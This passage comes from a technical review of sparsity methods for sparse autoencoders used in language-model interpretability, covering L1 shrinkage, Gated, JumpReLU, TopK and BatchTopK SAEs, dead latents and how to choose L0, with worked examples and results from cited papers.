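An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to the loss for every active latent, whatever its value, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Trying every combination of active latents is not feasible either. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017), which addresses the same problem for a network's weights, points out that $n$ weights have $2^n$ possible on–off states. With 50 latents, there would be about $10^{15}$ combinations to check for each activation.

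The L1 penalty replaces the step with a straight line. Its gradient is $\lambda$ for every active latent, so training pushes all of them towards zero, and the ones that contribute little to the reconstruction reach it. The drawback is that the penalty depends on how large a latent is, as well as on whether it is active.

### Shrinkage

Take a single latent with a feature direction of length 1, and let $a$ be the value that would reconstruct the activation exactly. Training chooses the value $z \ge 0$ that minimises

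$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

The derivative is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If that number is negative, the best permitted value is 0, so

$$z^* = \max(a - \lambda/2,\ 0).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the L1 penalty shrinks a true value of 2 to 1.75. This makes the reconstruction slightly wrong, but the loss is 0.9375, lower than the 1.0 the correct value would give. Any true value below 0.25 becomes zero.

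An L0 penalty would instead add $\lambda$ to the loss whenever the latent is active, whatever its value, so the best nonzero value is $a$ itself. Setting the latent to zero would avoid the penalty but add $a^2$ in squared error. The latent should therefore stay active whenever $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is about 0.71 here.

| True value | Value under L1, λ = 0.5 | Value under L0, λ = 0.5 |
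|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2 |

L1 subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose the largest share of their value.

### What happens to spread-out signals

A signal of length 1 that lies along one feature direction shrinks to 0.75 under L1. Suppose another signal of length 1 has equal components along 100 orthogonal directions. Each component is 0.1, because $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. All of them are below 0.25, so L1 reduces the whole signal to 0.

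Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, turn this into a theorem. They model the activation on a piece of written reasoning as

$$x = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is random variation across $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. It represents the many ways of wording and organising the same reasoning. The dictionary contains every one of these directions, so anything missing from the reconstruction is missing because of the penalty. The expected sum of squares of the latents for $g$ is at most

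$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\ \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and 100 directions, $u$ is 2.5 and the bound is 1.4 per cent of the signal's original sum of squares. The exact expectation is about 0.24 per cent. The cue keeps 56 per cent of its original sum of squares. With 400 directions, the bound for the signal falls below one part in a million.

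Removing the shrinkage caused by L1 does not remove the bias against spread-out signals. An L0 penalty of 0.5 would still discard a component of 0.1, because keeping it would reduce the squared error by only 0.01. Ma and colleagues also prove a bound for TopK: if 32 latents can be active and the variation covers 10,000 directions, the latents capture at most 7 per cent of it.

The theorem depends on the variation being random. A signal that always has the same proportions along 100 directions lies along a single direction, so an SAE could learn one latent for it. The theorem also assumes a fixed, perfect dictionary and does not describe how an SAE learns one.

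Ma and colleagues examined latents that other researchers might label "reasoning features". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the latents, including those with small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 of the 100 latents showed a large effect, and Ma and colleagues counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting words.

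They tested 248 of the remaining latents with the help of a language model, which wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the latent should not activate. No latent passed. Amplifying the top three latents in one model did not improve its accuracy on either of two reasoning benchmarks, and on one it fell from 37.9 per cent to as low as 13.6 per cent.

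These results fit the theorem but do not test it, because Ma and colleagues used existing SAEs and did not vary the sparsity penalty. Choosing latents by how differently they activate on two kinds of text would favour latents for cue words in any dictionary that has them. Ma and colleagues also accept that information about reasoning may be distributed over many latents, in which case a search for single latents would miss it. The experiments are good evidence against labelling a latent solely by how its activation differs between two kinds of text.

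### Reading the reconstruction–sparsity curve

To compare methods, researchers train each kind of SAE several times with different values of $\lambda$. They then plot each SAE's reconstruction quality against its average L0, and the points for one method form its reconstruction–sparsity curve. The curve rises because more active latents usually allow better reconstruction. One method beats another if its curve is higher at every L0.

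The gap can be measured vertically, as the gain in reconstruction at the same L0, or horizontally, as the number of active latents saved at the same reconstruction quality. Where the curve is nearly flat, the horizontal gap can look large even when the gain in reconstruction is small. For example, if loss recovered rises only from 0.97 to 0.98 as L0 goes from 40 to 80, a method that gains 0.01 at an L0 of 40 needs half as many active latents to reach 0.98. Dictionary size also affects the comparison, because larger dictionaries tend to reconstruct better at the same L0.

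### Gated SAEs

An encoder has to determine which latents are active and estimate how strongly. Sparsity requires a penalty on the first task, but the same penalty biases the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give each task its own path:

$$g = W_{\mathrm{gate}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{gate}}, \qquad m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{mag}}\big).$$

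The latent value $z_i$ equals $m_i$ if $g_i$ is above zero, and is 0 otherwise. To save parameters, each row of $W_{\mathrm{mag}}$ is the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned positive number. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g)) \rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies the L1 penalty to the gate values only. The third is the error when the gate values alone are used to reconstruct the activation. It is needed because the on–off step has no gradient, so the first term cannot train the gate. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values do not distort the feature directions. In the example above, the gate value could settle at 1.75 while the latent's output is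 2.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. A Gated SAE needs up to 50 per cent more computation per training step than a standard SAE, so they gave the standard SAEs dictionaries 50 per cent larger. The Gated SAEs still had the better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered at every site tested, and at many sites they matched the standard SAEs' loss recovered with half the L0. Their reconstructions were also about the right size, while those of the standard SAEs were too small.

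Correcting the shrinkage accounts for little of this gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a standard SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE. L1 must therefore also have led the standard SAE to learn directions that reconstruct less well, which rescaling after training can't fix.

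The evidence that gated SAEs are more interpretable is weaker. Raters judged 342 latents from two of the models without knowing which kind of SAE each came from, scoring 0 for uninterpretable, 1 for maybe and 2 for interpretable. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a test for a real advantage gave $p = 0.06$. This is consistent with a modest improvement but does not establish one. All the raters were authors or their colleagues.

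### JumpReLU and a trainable L0 penalty

With shared weights, a Gated SAE is equivalent to an SAE with a different activation function, JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train this version directly. Each latent learns its own threshold, and the loss contains L0 itself:

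$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0.$$

For any single activation, a tiny change in a threshold normally changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over all activations behaves differently. If a threshold rises slightly, a few activations whose values were just above it now fall below, and the average loss changes smoothly as they do. Its gradient is

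$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = \big(\Delta(\theta) - \lambda\big)\, p(\theta).$$

$\Delta(\theta)$ is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off when its value is exactly at the threshold. Switching it off also reduces the penalty by $\lambda$. The density $p(\theta)$ describes how often values fall near the threshold. In the one-latent example, $\Delta(\theta) = \theta^2$. A threshold of 0.5 gives $\Delta = 0.25$, which is less than $\lambda = 0.5$, so gradient descent raises the threshold to 0.71, the L0 cut-off in the table above.

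Training estimates this gradient from each batch's sample of activations, using only the values within a narrow window around the threshold. The window was 0.001 wide in these experiments, after rescaling the activations. A window that is too narrow contains few values and gives noisy estimates, while one that is too wide includes values whose effect differs from that of values at the threshold. The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so the other parameters learn from reconstruction error alone. A variant replaces the penalty with $\lambda(\lVert z \rVert_0 / L_0^{\mathrm{target}} - 1)^2$, which lets a researcher choose the L0 in advance.

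On Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at a given sparsity, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that TopK improves on standard SAEs by a margin that grows with scale.

Again, interpretability hardly changed. Five people rated 405 latents, and the results for JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs were similar. Automated interpretability scores, here the correlation between predicted and actual latent values, differed slightly on average between the three kinds of SAE, much less than they varied between latents within each kind. A randomly initialised SAE scored clearly worse. A language model wrote a description of each latent from a set of texts and then predicted the latent's values on those same texts, so the scores do not show that the descriptions hold for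 new text.

### Smooth approximations of L0

Another option is to replace the L0 step with a steep but smooth curve. *Variable Selection Using a Smooth Information Criterion for Distributional Regression Models* (2021), a work on choosing variables in statistical models, uses

$$\phi_\epsilon(z) = \frac{z^2}{z^2 + \epsilon^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.998 for a value of 2 and 0.5 for a value of 0.1. Its slope is 5 at 0.1 but only 0.0025 at 2, so the penalty hardly shrinks large values. As $\epsilon$ gets smaller, the function comes closer to L0, but its slope becomes steeper over a narrower range and almost zero elsewhere. This brings back the original problem with L0 and makes optimisation near zero unstable.

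The slope of $\phi_\epsilon$ is zero at $z = 0$, so very small values can remain active with little penalty. The function $z/(z+\epsilon)$ has a slope of $1/\epsilon$ there, so it pushes small values all the way to zero, much as L1 does.

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* gives each weight a random switch with a learned probability of being on. It penalises the expected number of switches that are on, which varies smoothly with those probabilities. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares a modified form of this method with TopK on a toy language-modelling task. The random switches gave a slightly higher loss than TopK at every level of sparsity. Under a strong penalty the model often switched off all its weights, so the experiment needed a limit on how far the penalty could fall. The test made a language model's own weights sparse,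 so it is only indirect evidence about SAEs and no evidence about how interpretable their latents are.

### Why latents die

A penalty that lowers latent values can make a latent's value before ReLU negative on every input. The latent's encoder row then receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, and the latent usually stays dead.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the geometry of the L1 problem causes some latents to stop activating. For a fixed dictionary, every activation has a best set of latent values under the L1 penalty. This set is unstable when two feature directions are very similar. If their cosine is 0.99, a small change in the activation can change the two latent values by ten times as much, and can switch one of them off. An SAE's encoder is a single linear layer followed by ReLU, which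 cannot reproduce such abrupt changes, and they attribute the inactive latents to this limitation.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, modifies the loss in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert_2^2.$$

The squared term makes the best latent values change more gently with the activation. To reduce shrinkage, the weights $w_i$ weaken the L1 penalty on latents that are often or strongly active. Each weight is the square root of $r/\bar z_i$, kept between 0.01 and 10, where $\bar z_i$ is a running average of the latent's value and $r$ is the mean of $\bar z_i$ over the most active 5 per cent of latents.

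Chaudhry and colleagues compared this method with TopK. The Pythia figures are means of three training runs.

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M, 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
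| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The new method usually had fewer dead latents, but its reconstruction was always worse, and much worse on Llama. The TopK SAEs lacked the auxiliary loss normally used to revive dead latents, so the table overstates the new method's advantage over TopK as researchers normally use it. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test interpretability.

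It is also unclear why the method works. Its penalty weights are largest for the least active latents, which should make more of them die. Chaudhry and colleagues begin training with equal weights to reduce this risk, yet elsewhere they credit the improvement to heavier penalties on highly active latents, which is the opposite of what their formula does. The squared term has a very small coefficient, $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, so it should matter mainly for directions that are almost identical. The method also doesn't eliminate shrinkage. On a measure where 1 means no shrinkage, it scored 0.876 on Pythia at an L0 of 128, while TopK scored 0.954.

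Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a different explanation, in which many latents are dead before training starts. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $w_i$ the encoder row of latent $i$. With biases of zero, the latent's value before ReLU is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first term is the same for every input. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, this term dominates. Latents whose encoder rows point away from the mean are then never active, whatever the input. Simon and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 inputs and random starting weights, the expected share of latents that ReLU silences is

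$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The share is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 30 per cent at $\gamma = 8$, and approaches 50 per cent for very large $\gamma$. With TopK, more latents die because the same few always have the largest values.

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents at the start was 0.82 for deaths through ReLU and 0.89 for deaths through TopK. Starting the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations removes the constant term. This reduced initial deaths from 83 per cent to almost none on the protein model ESM3, and from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3. It also improved the surviving latents. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048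 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

The evidence for this second account is stronger, because the account predicts which layers will have dead latents, and removing the supposed cause removes most of them. It also casts doubt on the first account, because the encoder that Chaudhry and colleagues describe does not subtract the mean, so a large mean may have killed some of their latents. Their synthetic test has the same problem. It makes feature directions similar by adding a shared component to all of them, which also gives the activations a large mean if the latent values in the data are positive. Repeating the experiments with centred activations would separate the two causes.

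The mean cannot be the only cause of dead latents. On Evo1, a genomic model, 73 per cent of latents were dead at the start even after centring, because four directions held 99 per cent of the variance. Simon and colleagues also note that a strong sparsity penalty or a high learning rate can kill latents during training, though they did not analyse this in detail. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, more latents appear dead when the L0 limit is very low, even with an auxiliary loss. Those latents were still active occasionally, and the paper interprets them as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

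### Why a better curve does not show better features

L0 counts active latents without regard to what they represent. Suppose a third of inputs are red but not square, a third are square but not red, and a third are both. An SAE with one latent for red and one for square can reconstruct every input with an average L0 of 1.33. An SAE with a separate latent for each of the three groups reconstructs the inputs equally well with an L0 of 1. The second SAE does better on a graph of reconstruction against L0, but none of its latents represents red in general.

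The human ratings are consistent with this. Gated SAEs halved L0 at many sites with at most a small gain in interpretability, and JumpReLU improved the curve further without detectably improving interpretability. In the synthetic experiments described earlier, SAEs with almost the same explained variance at the same L0 recovered very different shares of the true features.

An average L0 also doesn't show how activity is distributed among latents. In the JumpReLU experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and that these latents tended to be less interpretable. Such latents made up less than 0.06 per cent of each dictionary, but 0.06 per cent of 131,000 latents is about 79, and 79 of them would add at least 8 to an average L0 that was always below 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest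 that a change to the loss could remove them, but that JumpReLU's curve might then fall back towards that of Gated SAEs, which would mean that part of JumpReLU's advantage in reconstruction comes from these less interpretable latents.

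## Fixing the number of active latents

A TopK SAE keeps its $k$ largest latents on every input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. With a sparsity penalty, the researcher instead sets the penalty's weight and finds out afterwards how many latents are active. TopK training needs no L1 penalty, but the results depend heavily on $k$, and the loss does not control the latents outside the top $k$.

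### How TopK works

The idea dates from 2013, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* adapted it to large language models. The encoder and the loss are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

This example uses an SAE with four latents whose feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The table gives the latent values on two inputs, before selection. Using all four values would reconstruct each input exactly.

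| Latent | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With $k = 2$, TopK keeps latents 1 and 2 on input A, and latents 3 and 1 on input B. The squared error on A is $0.7^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.50$, all from the two dropped latents. Latent 1 keeps its correct value of 2.0, whereas an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ would have shrunk it to 1.75.

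*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tests directly for shrinkage by holding the feature directions and the set of active latents fixed, then searching for the latent values that best reconstruct each activation. For SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, these values tended to be higher than the encoder's, whereas for TopK SAEs they were equally likely to be higher or lower. Correcting the values closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two kinds of SAE, much as Rajamanoharan and colleagues found when they rescaled the latents of a standard SAE.

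TopK gives every input the same number of latents. Input B needs little more than latent 3 but has to use two latents, while input A would benefit from a third. In real text, the first token carries hardly any information but still gets as many latents as a token late in a complicated sentence.

The dropped latents cause a different problem. Latent 3 happens to have the correct value on input A, but that value doesn't affect the loss, so training does nothing to make it correct. Anyone who later runs the SAE with a larger $k$ adds such untrained values to the reconstruction. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found that reconstruction error in SAEs for image models rose when they kept more latents than in training, so in this sense a TopK SAE overfits to its training $k$.

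### Reviving dead latents

A latent that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it cannot improve. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures. The paper's remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

Training counts a latent as dead once it has been inactive for about 10 million tokens. At each step, the SAE computes its reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$. It then takes the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and uses only these to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss is

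$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha \approx 1/32.$$

The second term trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the current dictionary reconstructs badly. Once a latent's value is large enough to enter the top $k$ on some input, it starts to learn from the main loss. The term adds about 10 per cent to training compute. Combining it with an initialisation that sets each encoder row parallel to its latent's feature direction reduced dead latents to 7 per cent in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

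The definition of "dead" also sets a rough lower limit on how often a latent can fire. A latent for a concept that appears once in 20 million tokens counts as dead most of the time, and the auxiliary loss keeps pulling it towards other uses.

### Sharing the budget across a batch

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. It keeps the $kN$ largest latent values across a batch of $N$ inputs. In the example, it keeps four latents across the two inputs, with values 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. Input A gets three of them and input B gets one. The total squared error over the two inputs falls from 0.5025 under TopK to 0.0225, at the same average L0.

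This rule is awkward after training, because the latents active on one text would depend on the other texts in its batch. BatchTopK therefore switches to a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value selected in each batch, averaged over many training batches. If that average is 0.6, a latent is active whenever its value exceeds 0.6. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with a single threshold for all latents.

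BatchTopK's gain in reconstruction over TopK can be small. *ClasSAE* (2026) reports that, at an L0 of about 380, BatchTopK explained 97.3 per cent of the variance and TopK 97.0 per cent. JumpReLU explained 98.6 per cent. BatchTopK and TopK differed more in the share of latents that were ever active on the validation data, at 71 and 46 per cent respectively.

### The choice of k

A smaller $k$ is a stronger constraint, so $k$ sets the strength of the regularisation, as $\lambda$ does in a penalty. Very small and very large values of $k$ are both useless. With unlimited latents and $k = 1$, an SAE could devote a separate latent to every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly without finding any structure. When $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the activation, the SAE can learn the directions of greatest variance and use them on most inputs. *Scaling and evaluating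 sparse autoencoders* found many such frequently active latents at $k = 512$ in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions.

Between these extremes, the best value of $k$ depends on the measure. In the same experiments, a larger $k$ made latents harder to describe with simple patterns of tokens. As $k$ increased, accuracy at detecting known concepts from single latents improved and then declined. Removing a single latent affected fewer of the model's output predictions as $k$ grew, until the trend reversed at $k = 512$.

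Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many latents should be active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares TopK with the L1 penalty on a toy network that represents 22 features well in eight dimensions. At an L0 of roughly 9 to 13, TopK's reconstruction error was about a tenth of L1's, but it recovered no more of the features. TopK recovered 23 per cent at an L0 of 9 and 11 per cent at 13, while L1 recovered 23 per cent at 10.7 and 15 per cent at 14.7. The strongest L1 penalty, which gave an L0 of 4.4, had the highest recovery, 77 per cent, and by far the worst reconstruction. TopK was not tested at an L0 that low, so the experiment is better evidence about the level of sparsity than about which method to use.

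### The case for a correct L0

The SAEs in that toy network had too many active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that having too few is at least as harmful and much more common. They claim that the correct L0 is the average number of features present, and that an SAE with any other L0 learns directions that mix features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest case has five features at right angles to one another, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents took on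 a negative component of it. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents took on no component of it.

A calculation with two features shows why training leads to the wrong answer. Suppose that 40 per cent of inputs contain only feature 1, 40 per cent contain both features, and the rest contain neither. Each feature has strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. A latent that points along feature 1 reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second group, for an average squared error of 0.40. If the latent instead points along a mixture of the two features in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the error is 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second, and the average falls to 0.15.

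Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs without biases. Tilt the latent for feature $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$. On inputs where latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present but has no latent to represent it, the squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two features' strengths. On other inputs, the error grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The slope of the average loss at the correct dictionary is therefore

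$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0,$$

where $A$ is the event that $j$ is present but left out while $i$ is represented. A small enough tilt always lowers the loss, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary.

The proof only partly matches the experiments. It implies a positive component of the missing feature whatever the correlation, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing without correlation and negative mixing when the correlation was negative. The biases are a likely reason for the difference. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so the latents only have to account for departures from that average, which depend on the correlation. Taken literally, the theorem also applies to TopK when $k$ equals the true average, because some inputs contain more features than average,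 whereas BatchTopK can give those inputs extra latents.

A larger toy case had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, mixing affected every latent. With L0 set to 18, some latents were mixed, but many remained correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built by hand from the true features had 4.88. The correct dictionary would therefore rank below a wrong one on a reconstruction–sparsity curve.

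The damage from a low L0 was also hard to undo. An SAE that began training at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the right features, but one that began at 2 and moved up to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

### Finding a good L0

Nobody knows how many features are present in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign. If many latents have absorbed a little of the same feature, their directions will be more alike. For an SAE with $m$ latents, they compute the average absolute cosine over all pairs of feature directions:

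$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

The researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$. In the toy data with 50 features, the minimum fell at the true L0 of 11.

The same test on language models used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. One Gemma curve was nearly flat over a wide range that included its minimum. In both models $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and sparse probing over more than 100 tasks worked best near that point. Many public SAEs, including those for models of this size, have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

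Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, and advise using it alongside probing where labelled data exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, starting high and following the slope of $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ downwards. This worked on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the measure is noisy, responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat just above the target. An existing alternative, approximate feature activation, adds latents for each input until their combined length is close to the input's. In the *ClasSAE* comparison, a version of this method gave an L0 of 1,184, about three times the level chosen for the other SAEs.

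Even on toy data, the best L0 depends on the SAE as well as on the network. An SAE with 25 latents for the 50 features can represent only the more frequent features, and its best L0 was 7.6 instead of 11. One value may not suit all latents either. In a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the single threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others. This would also explain why JumpReLU SAEs, which can adjust each latent's threshold, lost less probing accuracy at high L0.

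Direct replies to *Sparse but Wrong* are hard to find, but other results limit its conclusion. In the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK missed almost every feature even with the correct L0, while TopK found nearly all of them. The features there overlapped much more than those in *Sparse but Wrong*, which made them harder to separate. A correct L0 may be necessary for good features, but it is not sufficient. *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial activations contain 34 features on average, is a harder test of the claim.

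Latents can also have similar directions without any fault in the SAE. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) points out that if a feature is a curve or surface, an SAE may cover it with many latents whose directions are close together. The paper found few near-duplicates in most SAEs for language models but a substantial share in SAEs for an image model. For language models the effect on $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ should be slight, since 100 similar latents out of 32,768 account for about one pair in 100,000.

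The toy experiments, the proof and the probing results together provide good evidence that a very low L0 damages SAEs. The figure of 200 for Gemma and Llama is less certain, because it is based on a few layers and on a bend in a curve that researchers locate by eye.

### Penalising the latents outside the top k

TopK was meant to replace sparsity penalties, but the two can be used together. Jacquier and colleagues apply a penalty to the latent values before the TopK selection and test two versions of it separately.

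Let $a_j$ be a latent's value after ReLU and before selection, and $z_j$ its value after selection. The off-support penalty is an L1 penalty on the latents that TopK drops:

$$R_{\mathrm{off}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{inputs}} \sum_j \mu_j\,(a_j - z_j).$$

For a selected latent, $a_j - z_j$ is zero, so the penalty does not shrink the values used in the reconstruction. It pushes $a_j$ towards zero on inputs where latent $j$ is not in the top $k$. The mask $\mu_j$ is 1 if latent $j$ is in the top $k$ for at least one input in the batch and 0 otherwise.

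In the four-latent example with $k = 2$, TopK selects latents 1, 2 and 3 on at least one of the two inputs and never selects latent 4. The penalty on input A is therefore 0.7, which comes from latent 3 and excludes latent 4's value of 0.1.

The mask helps prevent latents from dying. A latent selected somewhere in the batch gets a gradient from the reconstruction error, which can balance the penalty. A latent selected nowhere in the batch gets no such gradient, so a penalty could only push it down. When Jacquier and colleagues removed the mask, the number of dead latents rose in nearly every setting, in one case from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192. At the largest $k$, the increase was sometimes small or zero.

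The ratio penalty applies to all latents allowed by the mask, whether selected or not:

$$R_{\mathrm{ratio}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{inputs}} \frac{\lVert \mu \odot a \rVert_1}{\lVert \mu \odot a \rVert_2},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If $n$ latents are active with equal values, the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so its square acts as an effective number of active latents. On input A, the values 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7 have a sum of 3.9 and a length of 2.44. The ratio is 1.60, and the effective number is 2.6. Doubling all the values leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty gives training no reason to shrink them. It favours a few large values over many moderate ones. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a related ratio for the same reason, but computes it for one latent across many inputs, so that each latent responds strongly to a few inputs and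 weakly to the rest.

### Results on image models

Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three vision models: CLIP and SigLIP2, which learned from captioned images, and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images. They used two image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, and set $k$ to 32, 64 or 128. They ran each method with three random seeds for each of the 18 combinations of model, image collection and $k$.

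Their main measure is the monosemanticity score, which asks whether the images that activate a latent resemble one another. For each latent, they rescale its values over all images to run from 0 to 1, and write $\tilde{z}_i$ for the result on image $i$. The score is a weighted average of the similarity between images:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<i'} \tilde{z}_i\,\tilde{z}_{i'}\, s_{ii'}}{\sum_{i<i'} \tilde{z}_i\,\tilde{z}_{i'}}.$$

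Here $s_{ii'}$ is the cosine similarity between the vision model's own outputs for the two images. Suppose three images have rescaled values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.2 with the third. The score is 0.66, close to the similarity of the two images that activate the latent strongly.

The table shows mean scores at $k = 32$. The last two columns give explained variance, which the paper calls $R^2$.

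| Model and images | Score, TopK | Score, off-support | Score, ratio | R², TopK | R², off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.425 | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 | 0.546 | 0.538 | 0.685 | 0.687 |
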